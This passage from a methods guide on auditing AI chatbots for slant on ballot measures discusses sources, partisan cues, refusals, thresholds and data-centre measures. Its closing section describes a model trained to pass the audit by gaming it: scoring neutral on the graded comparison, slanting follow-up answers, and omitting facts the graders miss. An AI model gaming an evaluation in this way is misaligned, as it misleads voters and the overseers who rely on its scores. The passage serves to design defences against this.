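The three-form test works best with web search turned off, because a search would find campaign pages for the real measure but none for its invented repeal. Many voters use search, though, so the researcher should also run the real form with search on and record the sources for each answer. To test the effect of sources, the researcher can have the chatbot answer from a fixed set of pages, then remove the yes campaign's website and ask again. If the score falls from 0.10 to zero, the lean probably came from that website, although the chatbot would still have given voters slanted answers.

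Voters may also mention their politics. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. Statements such as "I am a Democrat" shifted the answers, to varying degrees. An audit can add such statements to its phrasings and report the results for each group separately. If answers favoured the tax by 0.25 for Democrats and opposed it by 0.25 for Republicans, the average would be zero even though neither group got balanced answers.

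Sarah Cen, the lead author of the MIT study, suggested to Kulp that chatbots could start with a fairly generic answer and let further discussion shape the conversation. An audit that stops after one answer would miss what follows. Khetan and Khetan found that models' commitment to a position rose from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale when a staged role-play replaced a single question, while their left-right scores changed little between stages. The role-play was designed to make models choose, so an ordinary conversation might have less effect. For Measure K, the researcher could follow each explanation with "Is it worth the money?" and "So how should I vote?", then score the first answer and the whole conversation separately.

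Refusals need their own column because a refusal isn't a balanced answer. Anthropic's evaluation separates refusals from caveats, so an answer full of warnings can still count as doing what the user asked. Suppose the chatbot refuses 40 of the 200 repeal questions and its other 160 answers average −0.30. Counting refusals as zero would change the repeal score to −0.24 and lower *a* from 0.20 to 0.17, so the chatbot would look fairer because it refused some questions. Excluding refusals can also distort the score, because the chatbot may refuse the phrasings that would have produced the most slanted answers.

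### Measures that affect AI developers

An audit is especially worthwhile when a measure affects the company that makes the chatbot. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media backed a California initiative on children's use of AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). The privacy group EPIC joined a coalition urging OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing that it would protect the company and limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). The initiative is not among the fourteen propositions in the state's official guide.

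AI companies need data centres to train and run their models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 measures about data centres, 28 to limit development and 13 to facilitate it, according to EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Two days after the election, OpenAI pledged to cover electricity and infrastructure costs at future data centres that it owns and operates.

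The link to a particular company is clearest in Port Washington, Wisconsin. In April, 66% of voters chose to require voter approval for certain large tax financing districts, which can support data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that the vote did not affect a $15 billion data centre project already planned by OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage. OpenAI still had an interest in the outcome, since similar rules could make later projects harder.

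These measures suit an audit because a yes vote restricted data centres in some and allowed them in others. The researcher could replace the data centre in a measure with an aluminium smelter that uses as much electricity and land and would bring as many jobs and as much tax revenue. If answers consistently express more doubt about the data centre's drawbacks than the smelter's, they favour the AI industry. Comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots wouldn't be enough to detect this slant, since their makers also need data centres. Finding a slant wouldn't show that a company intended it, because the text a model learned from could also have caused it.

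### Where to draw the line

Human judgement should set the threshold for a single answer, because the scale itself gives no reason to count 0.3 as advocacy but not 0.2. Suppose supporters and opponents of the measure read 1,000 answers and agree that 100 are slanted and 900 are fair. The researcher can then use these judgements to compare two thresholds for the AI graders.

| Flag an answer if its score is at least this far from zero | Slanted answers flagged | Fair answers flagged |
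|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| 0.5 | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 |

The lower threshold catches 30 more slanted answers but wrongly flags 36 more fair ones. It is the better choice if missing a slanted answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as flagging a fair one (36 ÷ 30).

If an audit misses a slanted answer, that answer can reach many voters, who may read little else about an obscure county measure. If an audit wrongly flags a neutral answer, the company may make its chatbot refuse questions or hedge needlessly. A low threshold therefore makes sense for choosing which answers people should review, but publicly accusing a chatbot of advocacy requires a higher one.

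False alarms make up a larger share of flags when slant is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were slanted, the 0.3 threshold would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 50 fair answers, so roughly nine in ten flags would be mistaken.

Judging the chatbot as a whole requires a separate limit on *a*. Suppose the researcher decides beforehand that an average lean of less than 0.05 is too small to matter. The corrected interval for Measure K, 0.07 to 0.29, lies entirely above that limit, so the researcher concludes that the chatbot's answers are slanted towards the tax. With a limit of 0.10, the same interval would be inconclusive, so a researcher who set the limit after seeing the results could pick one that gave the verdict they wanted.

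### A model trained to pass

A company could train a model until *a* reaches zero and still have a slanted chatbot. The model might learn to include every item on the Measure K checklist but leave out equally important facts about the next measure. It might write a balanced first answer, then favour one side when the voter asks a follow-up. It could also learn to slant its answers in ways graders tend to miss, such as omissions. All of this could happen without the company intending it, because training only has to reward a better score.

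Published tests show that a model can score near zero on one comparison and still be biased. Huang compared answers to opposite questions, such as whether a model approves or opposes an action. One configuration of GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on this comparison (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1), but a fuller test found a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. The same could happen with two forms of Measure K. Adding the adopt and repeal scores gives 2(y − s), so a model with strong preferences of 0.3 for both yes (y) and the status quo (s) would appear to have neither.

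Fixing one bias can also create the opposite bias. When Lee and colleagues prompted models to consider moral principles before answering, the models were less biased towards inaction, but some of the improvement could coincide with a shift towards choosing action in both versions. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the full distribution of answers, not just the rate of one bias.

An auditor can make the score harder to game by keeping some ballot measures, phrasings and checklists secret and replacing them after each round. The auditor should also test accuracy and helpfulness, so that vague answers and refusals don't count as improvements. Supporters and opponents should keep reading a sample of answers after each round of training. If the graders' scores move towards zero but both groups still find that the answers favour the tax, the model has probably learned to satisfy the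 graders without becoming fairer.
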